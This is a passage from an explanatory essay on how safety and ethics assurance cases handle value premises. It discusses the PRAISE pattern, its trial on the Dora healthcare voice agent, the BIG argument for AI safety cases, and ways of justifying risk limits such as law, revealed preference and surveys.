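The first, JG3, is that the author has removed "ethically problematic role combinations", an idea from Hansson's work on the ethics of risk. No group should bear only risk. Anyone who bears a risk and gains very little should receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy should be unduly constrained. The service fails the first test for taxi drivers, who could lose their jobs and would get nothing in return. The operator would have to change the service or compensate them. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that using the taxis would be unacceptable if the operator could not remove the problem.

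The next goal, JG4, is that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Most passengers might find the taxis convenient while disabled passengers cannot get into them. Low-income residents might have to travel farther to find affordable transport. Each group may still get some benefit, so these problems may not show up under JG3.

The remaining distribution goes to JG5, where a team from several disciplines meets the affected groups or representatives they trust. They use **reflective equilibrium**, a procedure best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to derive principles of justice. Participants repeatedly compare their intuitive judgments about the case with ethical principles and with technical, financial or legal facts, and propose changes wherever these conflict. They reach equilibrium when everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise.

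Agreement on the robo-taxi might depend on several changes. The council could publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed standard. The operator could guarantee passengers' privacy, and the displaced drivers could get retraining or other jobs.

A company with money and good lawyers could dominate such a meeting. Rawls's remedy was to have people reason as if they did not know their position in society and might turn out to be the operator or a redundant driver. Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a real meeting could do this. They prefer an approach based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which participants look for a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject. They also recommend good representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on that aim.

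JG5 has a gap that better meetings would narrow but not close. An author can show that the participants agreed, perhaps by citing signed minutes, but the top goal is about what people could *reasonably* reject. Porter and colleagues stress that this differs from what they actually reject. For example, the drivers might accept poor compensation because they expect to lose their jobs anyway, or the operator might refuse fair compensation because it does not want to pay. The author therefore also needs the premise that an agreement reached under these safeguards is good evidence that nobody could reasonably object.

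### Why the choice of principles has its own argument

PRAISE turns several value judgments into claims. For example, the author has to show under JG3 that no group takes all the risk while another gets all the benefit, which nobody has to mention in a safety case with a single risk limit.

Porter and colleagues also support their choice of principles. An away goal beside the main argument, CG1, states the claim that the principles provide a plausible normative basis for achieving ethically acceptable uses of AI, and points to a separate confidence argument. They explain in a footnote that they used a separate confidence argument, an idea they credit to the 2011 proposal described earlier, because it allows "a more expressive and more sustained justification" than a justification element does. This is a practical example of promotion by people from the university that developed the notation.

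The confidence argument summarizes reasons that Porter and colleagues give in their prose:

- Companies and public bodies published more than 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, and reviews of them found broad agreement on the values involved.
- Those values overlap strikingly with the four principles of medical ethics.
- Medical staff have been able to use the four principles, so engineers and others without philosophical training may be able to as well.
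- The four cover many other values. Privacy and security come under non-maleficence, for instance, and consent and dignity under autonomy.

The first two reasons show that many organizations endorse these values. They support a "plausible normative basis" only if the reader accepts such agreement as evidence that the values are right, and the taxi drivers might object that they weren't consulted. Porter and colleagues treat the agreement only as a starting point, and they claim only that their principles are plausible, not that no others would work. It would therefore be a little harsh to call their argument an appeal to common practice, one of the fallacies on Greenwell and colleagues' list.

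In the 2022 preprint *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter and colleagues explain that they excluded responsibility from their list of principles because it is complex and involves its own methods, particularly legal ones. They expect a separate argument about responsibility to connect eventually to PRAISE, their argument pattern. Because they give their reasons, a reviewer can ask whether a particular system needs that argument sooner.

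### Three definitions left in context

Other value judgments in PRAISE remain in context elements, including the one the top goal depends on. HC1 defines a use as "ethically acceptable" if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

This definition comes from the social contract tradition, which judges arrangements by whether free and equal people would agree to them. Porter and colleagues argue that it gives every affected group equal respect, and that if powerful parties dominated the decision, the people who lost out would have good reason to reject it. Both arguments are serious, but they support one side of an old dispute. Suppose the robo-taxis would prevent ten deaths a year but put 200 drivers out of work, and the operator will not compensate the drivers. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, might call the service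 acceptable because ten lives matter more than 200 jobs. A contractualist, who asks what each person could reasonably reject, might say that the drivers can reject the service as long as the operator could afford to compensate them. The two agree on all the facts but disagree about the moral principle, and HC1 adopts the contractualist's principle by definition.

HC1 makes its value judgment easier to see than the definition of "adequately safe" does in the insulin pump case. If a reader replaces "ethically acceptable" with its definition, the word "reasonably" remains, which Porter and colleagues explicitly call normative. The reader can still see that a value judgment is involved, but can't tell from the diagram what justifies that particular judgment.

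The priority of justice also depends on HC1. Justice comes directly beneath the top goal because Porter and colleagues hold that nobody could reasonably reject an equitable distribution. But a resident might reasonably reject one if a bus service would distribute its benefits just as fairly at half the risk. The matrices cover only the taxis' effects on each group, so the author would have to add a comparison with the bus.

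JC3 defines an "equitable" distribution as one that recognizes existing injustice and differences between groups, and "aims to treat people fairly" in light of them. This replaces one evaluative word, "equitable", with another, "fairly", but it does rule out some views, such as that a fair distribution can ignore history. The discussion of JG4 supports ruling that view out by quoting the observation that these technologies operate on people and places that are "already economically and socially stratified". A system that treats everyone alike may therefore leave the worst-off further behind. However, the definition doesn't specify how much priority they should get. One reviewer might be satisfied if fares for residents with low incomes did not rise, while another might want the operator to subsidize them. The word "aims" is also weak for a claim about results, because an operator could aim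 to treat people fairly and fail to do so.

AC2 is meant to define an "undue" constraint on autonomy. Porter and colleagues say that this "remains a question for debate" and list kinds of constraint it would cover, such as nudging, deception and lack of consent. But one of the goals for those kinds is that the system does not *unduly* nudge or coerce people, which repeats the word AC2 is meant to define. Someone who is still unsure can reconsider the question at JG3, but the test there is again that nobody's autonomy is unduly constrained.

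The same difficulty affects harm. The published version of the paper lists the thresholds for tolerable risk and tolerable constraints among its open questions. It gives three reasons that might justify exposing people to a risk: the risk is small and improbable, the people exposed benefit from it, or the benefits are overriding. Under the third, a large enough benefit to passengers could justify almost any risk to pedestrians at this stage, whereas HSE's upper limits protect each person however much others gain. People applying the justice module might still catch the problem, but only if they think the distribution is unfair.

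### A trial on a healthcare voice agent

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first attempt to apply PRAISE to a real system, Dora. Dora is an AI voice agent that telephones patients for routine conversations, such as checking on them after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had commissioned it by then. A team of three researchers from York and three people from Ufonia, which makes Dora, held four workshops, each on different modules of the pattern. They published a table of findings for patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer, with a longer discussion of each.

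The evidence for some benefits was good. In one hospital setting, 445 of the 742 patients who answered and completed a call (60%) then needed no appointment with a clinician. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Patients who could not use Dora, for example because they spoke little English, might still gain from shorter waits. On one cataract pathway, the average time to a follow-up fell from six weeks toward a target of three to four.

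The workshops were most useful for understanding the position of frontline clinicians. The team found that the existing safeguards addressed risks to patients, hospitals and the company more thoroughly than risks to the clinicians who work with Dora's results. Dora might reduce burnout by taking over repetitive calls, but it might also increase burnout by leaving clinicians with only the difficult cases. Trainees would also lose some of their practice. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so an individual clinician generally can't refuse, yet might be blamed if something goes wrong. An assessment of patient safety alone could easily have missed this problem. It is also a problem of responsibility, the principle that PRAISE leaves out, although the team found it by considering autonomy.

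Kaas and colleagues concluded that problematic role combinations "do not clearly arise" from the use of Dora. This conclusion assumes that the constraints on patients and clinicians are not undue, which AC2 leaves open. They give a reason to think this is true for patients, who can often opt out of a treatment pathway in the NHS but are not always asked to opt in. Clinicians already follow many protocols set by their department or by national bodies, but Kaas and colleagues leave open whether Dora constrains them unduly. These comparisons show that Dora is not unusual. To conclude that its constraints are acceptable, a reader would also have to think that patients and clinicians have enough say in the NHS as it is.

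The reflective equilibrium stage produced practical suggestions. Patients could choose a human caller or get a number to ring with concerns. The hospital and the company could invest some of their gains in staff, and hospitals could make clear who is responsible when Dora makes a mistake. But patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators had not yet joined the discussions, and under JG5 the affected groups or representatives they trust should take part. Half the team worked for a company that profits from Dora. The team planned further workshops with more people and described these results as interim.

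Kaas and colleagues also thought that the wider health system might have to change a great deal before nobody could reasonably object to Dora. So by the definition in HC1, the trial had not established the top goal, although hospitals were already using Dora. This counts somewhat in favor of the pattern, because a team with an interest in a positive answer did not use the pattern to produce one.

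They left out environmental damage for reasons of scope. They also found no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills, or either of these with a loss of autonomy, which is a harder problem. The matrices put such things side by side without showing how to weigh them. An argument that faster treatment for patients outweighs the burden on clinicians needs a value premise, and no cell of a matrix contains one.

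The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, a web page for potential users, calls the pattern a possible "gold standard" and gives the Dora study as its example of PRAISE in action. The study supports the smaller claim that the pattern can help a team notice people it might otherwise have overlooked. No comparison team assessed Dora in another way, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to PRAISE and how much to holding four workshops on ethics.

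### Putting safety inside an ethics argument

PRAISE can also form the top of an ordinary safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places it above York's existing patterns for the safety of a whole system and of the AI models inside it. The "balanced" in BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) means that developers should not make a system safer in ways that unjustifiably compromise other values, such as fairness or human autonomy.

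They give three reasons for putting ethics at the top of the argument. First, keeping people safe is itself an ethical obligation. Second, claims about safety are hard to separate from claims about other principles. For example, if a hospital relies on doctors to catch an AI system's errors, the doctors need enough autonomy to overrule the system, and the safety argument is weaker if they lack it. Third, principles such as transparency and privacy often conflict, so somebody has to make the trade-offs openly and let others challenge them.

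The BIG Argument's justice module provides a place for weighing risks against benefits, which Goemans and colleagues left to someone else in their template. The same top goal can cover both a general-purpose model and a robo-taxi. The justice module is still an empty template. A developer who fills it in would have to state who benefits from the model and who is at risk, but would get no help deciding how much risk is too much.

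One of Habli and colleagues' examples shows how a value judgment low in an argument could also be addressed at the top. An AI system on a satellite looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Its requirements include detecting 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, and raising no more false alarms than a current service, which averages 52 a month. A context element states these requirements, and a separate confidence argument covers whether they are sufficient. Engineers can work out how many fires the system would miss at that rate, but whether missing one in 20 is acceptable depends partly on who lives near those fires. In a town, a neighbor would probably call the fire service anyway, but people in a remote valley might depend on the satellite. The confidence argument could cover this, though an engineer writing it might think only about the average. If there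 were an ethics argument above, the missed fires would also belong in the matrix of remaining risks, which would have a separate row for the people in the valley.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning principles into requirements. They suggest one that starts from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and illustrate it with a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot can control the curtains and heating, and a support team can monitor it remotely. Monitoring may make the user safer, but it also threatens their privacy while they are undressed. Developers work out rules for such situations with the people concerned and encode them in a formal language, which should make conflicts between rules easier to find. Someone still has to decide which rule takes priority, and a user who values privacy more than a quick rescue may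 disagree with their family about that.

### Who chooses the principles

In PRAISE, researchers chose the principles before considering any particular system, and CG1 records their reasons. Porter and colleagues call this the top-down half of a hybrid approach. In the other half, the people affected by a system help to fill in and check the pattern, and may get it revised.

Christopher Burr and David Leslie's Ethical Assurance is an alternative that Habli and colleagues describe as bottom-up. Porter and colleagues use that term for approaches in which the people directly affected help design the argument pattern. Some of the reasons for the pattern's principles are then in a record of who took part and what they said, so a reviewer would need that record as well as the diagram.

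The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, took a third approach in its work on digital mental health technologies. It published two narrower argument patterns, one for showing that a technology is fair and one for showing that people can get an explanation of how it works. The researchers chose these subjects mainly to reflect themes that workshop participants had raised. They called fairness an obvious choice but thought explainability needed more defense, because many of the participants' concerns could have come under several principles. They give these reasons in the text that introduces the patterns, not in the patterns themselves. If a company copied only the fairness pattern into its safety case, readers would not see those reasons or learn that workshop participants had raised other concerns.

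Each arrangement has a weakness that can show up in the record. Researchers who choose principles in advance may miss what matters to the people near a particular system, as the drivers might complain. If the affected people choose, the developer may still decide whom to invite. A robo-taxi company that consulted only commuters might end up with convenience as a principle and no mention of jobs. Fixed principles make it harder to skew the argument this way and let a regulator compare one company's argument with another's, so PRAISE seems the better starting point for a regulator, as long as people affected by each system can get the pattern changed.

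### Objections to working from principles

Some critics think ethical principles are the wrong place to start. Munn argues that organizations' published AI principles are meaningless because the organizations seldom define contested words or explain what to do when principles conflict, isolated because engineers ignore them at work, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

Porter and colleagues reply that they explain their terms and that the justice module is a place to deal with conflicts. The pattern also leaves room for the detailed work that Munn prefers. For example, investigating where training data came from belongs under non-maleficence. On enforcement, Porter and colleagues expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as regulators start to use such frameworks.

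The reply about isolation is the strongest, because an engineer who fills in the pattern has to connect each principle to evidence about a particular system. The reply about meaning works for "autonomy" but not for "undue", and the result of the Dora trial partly depended on that word. Nothing in the pattern itself prevents a company from filling it in badly, or stopping halfway, until a regulator or customer demands something better.

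Casuists also object, because they think that hard moral cases are unique and that people should judge them by comparison with clear ones. One critic of the four principles in medical ethics fears that relying on them will override people's "proper feeling for the deeper demands of ethics". Porter and colleagues answer that principles and cases can complement each other. They add that applying the pattern takes judgment, and warn users not to treat it as a checklist.

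JG5 partly supports this answer, since participants start partly from their intuitions about the case and can bring in principles beyond the original ones. If all the participants felt that the taxi drivers were being treated badly, they could still change the service even if no principle on the list explained why. But the casuist has a point about the earlier modules. Whoever fills in the matrices decides which groups get a row, and a group left out of the matrices may not be represented in the discussion.

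Porter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The people affected by a robo-taxi could include miners who extract minerals for its parts, workers who label its training images, and future generations affected by its environmental impact. Leaving these people out makes the argument manageable, but Porter and colleagues warn that it can become "wilful myopia". Future people cannot attend a meeting or reject anything, so someone else has to decide whether to give them a row.

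## Deciding which value premises to turn into claims

Porter and colleagues gave their choice of principles an argument of its own but left the meaning of "ethically acceptable" in a context element. Anyone who writes a safety case must likewise decide whether to leave each value premise in a contextual element or promote it, which means rewriting it as a goal that needs its own support. Promotion takes work, and promoting every value premise would make the rest of the argument hard to follow, so it helps to have a way of deciding which ones to promote.

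### Warrants and backing

Turning a value premise into a claim adds two things that Toulmin, whose scheme for laying out arguments influenced GSN, called a warrant and its backing. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. A skeptic can accept the birthplace and still ask what it has to do with nationality. The answer is the warrant, a general statement that licenses the step: people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) quotes Toulmin as saying that such statements "can act as bridges". If the skeptic then asks why anyone should believe the warrant, the answer is its backing, here British nationality law.

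In the small plant safety case, the warrant is that a one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable, and the backing would be whatever makes it tolerable.

GSN has no element for warrants. A strategy only describes the step in the argument, and SCSC says that a justification can provide "backing for the argument described by the strategy". If an author writes "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable" in a justification, they put the warrant where the backing should go. A reader may then treat the limit as backing, although it needs backing itself.

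Promoting a value premise separates the warrant from its backing by making the warrant a goal and putting the backing beneath it. Assurance 2.0, a stricter method based on CAE, has a place for both from the start, whereas an author using GSN has to remember to ask for the backing. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the argument steps in Assurance 2.0 as "bridging rules", and Rushby (2024) notes that each step usually has a side-claim, as in the CAE templates for frontier AI.

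### Why promote a value premise

An author who writes a value premise as a goal has to support it or mark it as undeveloped. SCSC also advises authors who cannot support a claim to weaken it, then work back up the structure and reword every higher claim that depended on it. This advice is about missing evidence, but it suits value premises too. Suppose an author can defend a risk limit of one in a million for the plant's paid staff but not for its neighbors. The author would have to narrow the top goal from "The plant is acceptably safe" to "The plant is acceptably safe for its staff". If the limit were written as an assumption, nothing would prompt this change, and the top goal would still cover the neighbors, for whom the author has no argument.

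A goal is also easier than an assumption to hand to somebody else. SCSC's rules for dividing an argument into modules let an author mark goals, and only goals, as "to be supported by contract", meaning that another module will support them. The first module's published interface then lists them among the goals that still need support. A company could pass "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable for the neighbors" to a committee that includes residents, while its engineers finished the rest of the argument.

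The people affected can also contest a value judgment more easily when it is stated as a claim. If the judgment is in an unstated step from several smaller goals to a larger one, a critic can't challenge it directly. Under SCSC's rules, the critic first has to add a strategy to the author's diagram and then challenge that. Once the premise is a claim, a critic can challenge the claim or any of the reasons beneath it.

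It is unclear how many residents would do so. *Fair by design* (2024), which presents a method and an open-source tool for ethical assurance cases, expects structured arguments to help affected people "understand and evaluate" claims about properties such as fairness, but says the tool may mainly interest developers. A company that wants objections from its neighbors will probably have to state the claim to them in plain words and ask whether they object.

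### Where the reasons stop

One objection is that promoting value premises to claims never ends, because a reviewer who gets reasons for a premise can ask for reasons for those reasons. Ancient Greek skeptics argued that any chain of reasons either goes on forever, circles back to something already used, or stops at a bare assumption. A goal structure must be finite, and SCSC forbids a goal from supporting itself even indirectly, so only the bare assumption is left. According to this objection, the author might as well stop at the first value premise.

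But support for factual claims also ends in assumptions. A fault tree analysis relies on component failure rates, which rely on the manufacturer's tests, which rely on calibrated instruments. An author must still support the failure rate claimed for the whole system. Engineers continue until they reach something that reviewers accept, and they can do the same with values. Residents who reject "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable for the neighbors" might accept "A risk is tolerable for the neighbors if it is at most a tenth of the risk that paid staff accept". If the staff accept a yearly risk of one in 100,000, the original limit follows. The argument still ends with an assumption, but one that fewer people dispute.

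Because GSN doesn't allow circles, it can't show how principles and judgments about cases support each other in reflective equilibrium, the procedure that PRAISE uses. Porter and colleagues put the procedure in a context element, and a diagram can record only what the participants agreed on.

The writer and logician Lewis Carroll described a different regress in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to make the Tortoise accept a simple piece of geometry. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

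- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. It asks Achilles to write down a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then accepts C but wants another premise, (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles's notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

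The argument needs the plant's value premise, because without it a sensible reviewer can accept the failure rate and reject the verdict. Promoting that premise therefore differs from adding the Tortoise's C, although both involve writing down a premise that licenses a step. Once the value premise is included, the argument is complete. Someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion has no remaining disagreement about risk. They have failed to draw an inference, and another goal would not help them.

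Philosophers still disagree about the lesson of the dialogue. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, thought that learning to infer means "learning to do something", not just learning how statements are related. If he is right, an author can stop adding to the argument when only a rule of inference is left to add.

That point is harder to identify in a real safety case because most assurance arguments fall short of proof, so a critic can always ask for one more premise. A workable rule is to stop adding premises when people who accept everything in the argument would no longer disagree about what is acceptable, even if they still doubt some of the facts.

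### Standing, disagreement and false authority

Engineers have no special authority on moral questions, yet an engineer who chooses a limit for a context element answers one without making it obvious. Promoting the value premise to a claim lets the engineer state the question and leave the answer to someone better placed. The risk is that the goal about the neighbors will still be undeveloped when a deadline approaches, and a manager will ask whichever engineer is available to write a few plausible sentences beneath it. An author can make this harder by recording from the start who is supposed to provide the support.

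Reasonable people will also keep disagreeing, however good the reasons are. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) offers one possible answer: accepting a claim means treating its argument as well enough grounded to justify the decisions that depend on it, not as the only correct argument. Different teams could therefore write different assurance cases for the same system, all of them acceptable.

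This works when the teams reach the same verdict for different reasons. It helps less when one team finds the plant acceptable and the other does not, because the plant will either open or stay closed. Promotion cannot settle that dispute, but it can show what it is about. If a regulator sees that both teams accept the same frequency for hazard H and disagree only about what the neighbors are owed, the regulator will know that another fault tree analysis would not resolve the disagreement.

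A harder objection to answer is that a diagram can make a contested value look like a proven result. A SupportedBy arrow presents the support as sufficient, whether the claim is about a failure rate or fairness. A residents' survey beneath "The risk is tolerable" is drawn in a circle, just like a fault tree analysis beneath a claim about a failure rate, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the survey settled the question.

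Toulmin's scheme is a partial remedy because it lets people qualify a warrant with words such as "presumably" and list exceptions to it. "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is presumably tolerable for neighbors who have had a say and who benefit from the plant" is hard to mistake for a measurement, and a reviewer can see from it which neighbors to ask about. If an author has only weak reasons for a goal, it is better to leave the goal undeveloped than to support it with them, because the hollow diamond marks the goal as not yet supported.

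Promotion also makes arguments longer. The control-system diagram has 22 elements. Promoting ten value premises and putting three elements beneath each would bring the total to 62. SCSC says that reviewing an argument can already take considerable expertise and effort. Porter and colleagues point out that a developer can distract people from its bad intentions by giving them too much information. Forty extra elements about values could also distract people when the developer has no bad intentions.

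Separate modules keep the main diagram small, but SCSC lets a module's author publish a few of its elements and hide the rest, for example to protect commercial secrets. Residents might then see the claim that a risk is tolerable but not the reasons for it. It is usually better to keep the argument short by turning only a few value premises into claims.

### Four questions

The author should first write each value premise as a full sentence, not as a label such as "Tolerability targets". Four questions then decide what to do with it:

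1. Would a different value change the verdict? Put in the strictest value that an affected person might seriously propose, and rework the argument. If the verdict stays the same, leave the premise in a context element and note which values you tried. If it changes, go on.
2. Do the people affected dispute it? Their silence counts as agreement only if they knew about the premise and had a real chance to object. If they had that chance and did not object, a declared assumption is enough. Otherwise, go on.
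3. Has an accountable body already settled it for this use? If the body was entitled to decide, gave its reasons and still stands by them, cite the decision and its edition in a context element. Add a goal that the decision covers this system and these people. If no body has settled it, go on.
4. Can anyone offer something in its support? If so, make the premise a goal and put the support beneath it. If not, leave the goal undeveloped, record who ought to complete it, and narrow the top claim to what the rest of the argument shows.

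The first question comes first because it takes little effort to answer, but an author who asks it about one premise at a time can get the wrong answer. Suppose the best estimate for hazard H is 2 in 100 million per year, a more cautious reading of the same evidence gives 2 in 10 million, and the limit is 1 in a million. The plant passes if the author changes only the estimate to the cautious one, or only makes the limit ten times stricter. It fails if both change, because 2 in 10 million is above the stricter limit of 1 in 10 million. An author who tested the two premises separately would leave both in context, although together they decide the verdict.

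Someone who wants the plant to open has a reason to answer these questions by saying that no serious alternative changes the verdict and that nobody objects, so a person outside the project should check the answers. Deciding who is affected and which alternatives are serious is also a value judgment. The procedure cannot remove that judgment, but a written record of the answers lets critics find it.

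### Six ways to record a value premise

The table compares the options, from the least work for the author to the most.

| Option | Who must do the work | What a reader sees | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited context | The body that made the decision, and any reader who looks it up | A definition or the name of a document | The verdict does not depend on it, or an accountable body has settled it |
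| Declared assumption | Anyone who wants to dispute it | A full sentence, marked A, with no reasons | The people affected know about it and accept it |
| Undeveloped goal | Whoever is supposed to complete it | A claim with a hollow diamond | It matters, and nobody has yet supported it |
| Assurance claim point | The author of a separate confidence argument | A small solid square with a reference | Someone has settled the value, but its fit with this system is in doubt |
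| Away goal | The author of another module | The claim and the module's name, but not the reasons | Several parts of the argument need it, or the reasons are long |
| Fully supported goal | The author, with people entitled to judge the question | The claim and the reasons beneath it | The verdict depends on it, and people dispute it |

SCSC allows the separate argument for an assurance claim point to be a paragraph of ordinary text. That may suit a value premise better than a diagram, since reasons about fairness often need qualifying.

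An away goal needs more care, because an author who uses one asserts that the claim's original context is consistent with the new one. SCSC gives the example of a property that must hold seven days a week, when the supporting module covers only Monday to Friday. However good the module's evidence is, it does not support the claim. Similarly, a module might contain a good argument that a one-in-100,000 risk is tolerable for paid staff who know about it. If an author uses that claim in an argument about the neighbors, the reasons won't apply, even though the wording matches exactly.

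### Three premises put to the questions

For the wildfire satellite described earlier, the value premise is that 52 false alarms a month is acceptable. Suppose tests show about 12 a month, and a fire chief who has to send out crews thinks the limit should be 20. The satellite passes either way, so the premise can stay in a context element with a note that a limit of 20 would not change the verdict. If the tests had shown 45 a month, the satellite would pass under the original limit but fail under the chief's, and the author would have to go on to the third question. The right place for a value premise therefore depends partly on the evidence, and an author should ask the first question again whenever the evidence changes.

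The plant described earlier exposes its staff to a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000. The value premise is HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would change the verdict. If the staff's union has asked for that stricter limit, people affected by the premise dispute it. But HSE has already settled the limit for workers, so the author can cite it and add the separate goals that such a citation needs.

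The union can still object, but its main disagreement is with HSE, which can change the limit for every plant. Someone writing a single safety case can't reasonably be expected to resolve it.

Lee and colleagues describe a kind of argument that infers acceptable risk from compliance with an established framework. Their example has two premises: system X adheres to "our safety framework", and "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". If an AI developer uses this argument with a framework it wrote itself, the judgment that the risk is acceptable depends entirely on the second premise. Outside critics dispute such frameworks, and most of the people exposed to the risk have never had a chance to object. No accountable body has settled the matter either, since the developer chose the framework.

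That leaves the question of support. The second premise is broader than the developer needs, because it covers every system that will ever follow the framework, and a single bad one would refute it. SCSC advises care with words such as "all" and "every" for this reason. The developer only has to defend a premise about system X, and can divide it into two goals:

- Following the framework keeps the risk from system X below a stated level.
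- A risk at that level is acceptable to impose on the people exposed to it.

Test results and incident records could support the first goal. The second is a value premise, and the developer may have little to support it except its own opinion. If so, the second goal should have a hollow diamond, and the top claim should be only that the risk from system X is below the stated level. A regulator who thinks that level is too high can then say so without disputing any test results.

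## How to support a value claim

In the last example, the AI developer had only its own opinion to support the claim that exposing people to a certain level of risk is acceptable. An author can do better by citing a law, a comparison with risks that people already accept, a survey, a discussion with the people affected or a moral argument. Each supports a slightly different claim, so the wording of the goal matters.

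"This limit is acceptable to the people exposed" can mean that those people accept it, which is a fact that a survey could establish. It can also mean that imposing the risk on them would be right. A top goal such as "The plant is acceptably safe" needs the second meaning. Without a further premise, evidence that people accept the limit doesn't establish that imposing the risk on them would be right.

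### Legal authority

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A company writing a safety case for a driverless taxi could cite the act to show that Parliament, which is entitled to decide for road users, chose this minimum.

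The act gives less support to the claim that the minimum is high enough, because it also allows a stricter standard. In June 2026 the department proposed staying at the minimum. It argued that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that a stricter British standard would go beyond draft international rules and delay the vehicles. A reviewer can examine these reasons. For example, the argument about delay supports the proposed standard only if the delay would lead to more deaths than a stricter standard would prevent.

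A law can settle what a company must do while people still disagree about whether the law is right. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

A law can also restrict what a regulator may consider when setting a limit. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) describes two conflicting American rules. A court decision about vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, prohibited the Environmental Protection Agency from considering cost when setting an acceptable level of risk. An executive order required agencies to compare the total costs and benefits of major regulations. An author could not cite a limit set under the court's rule as evidence of a good balance between cost and safety, because the agency was not allowed to consider cost.

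### Risks that people already accept

Where no law sets a limit, an author can compare the risk with others that people live with. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the engineer Chauncey Starr, is the best-known attempt to turn such comparisons into a rule. Starr argued that society reaches acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics can show what it accepts, a method called revealed preference. His figures suggested that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk. They also suggested that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones.

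In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to the same data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, risk rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify about 64 times the risk. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them.

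After Otway and Cohen removed natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, the involuntary curve rested on just three points. One was electric power, whose benefit Starr valued at about $1,000 per person a year. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100, and concluded that the results depended too heavily on choices like this one. A risk limit derived from Starr's formula would have the same problem.

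People may not accept the risks they live with, a more basic weakness that better data would not fix. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the current risks too high. The risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits, but the levels of risk they would have found acceptable rose with the benefits. Starr may have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that current risks already reflected that trade-off.

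Members of one organization are not a cross-section of the public, but *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that later studies consistently found the same dissatisfaction with current risks. These studies also found that people's judgments depend on more than whether a risk is voluntary. Familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe seem to matter too.

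A defender of Starr could reply that actions are better evidence than questionnaire answers, since people who call driving too dangerous still drive. But someone with no other way to get to work has not shown that they find the danger acceptable.

Comparisons are more useful for exposing an inconsistency than for setting a limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Anyone who would tolerate it from AI has to explain what makes AI different. They might point to larger benefits. They might also reply that the 10% is a way of expressing great uncertainty, not a measured failure rate, which Axios says can be the case inside AI companies. Whether either difference justifies the risk is a further value question, which the comparison helps to identify.

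### Surveys of acceptable risk

A more direct method is to ask people what they would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent did this for road deaths in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers approached people in public places and randomly assigned them to questions about either ordinary or self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The final sample was 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China. Liu and colleagues used the ratings to calculate the death rate that a given share of respondents would accept.

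| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that half would accept from ordinary cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

They conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. This ratio compares the risk people would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers, not with actual road deaths. The death rate that half the respondents would accept from self-driving cars is about 38 times lower than the actual rate in South Korea and 376 times lower in China.

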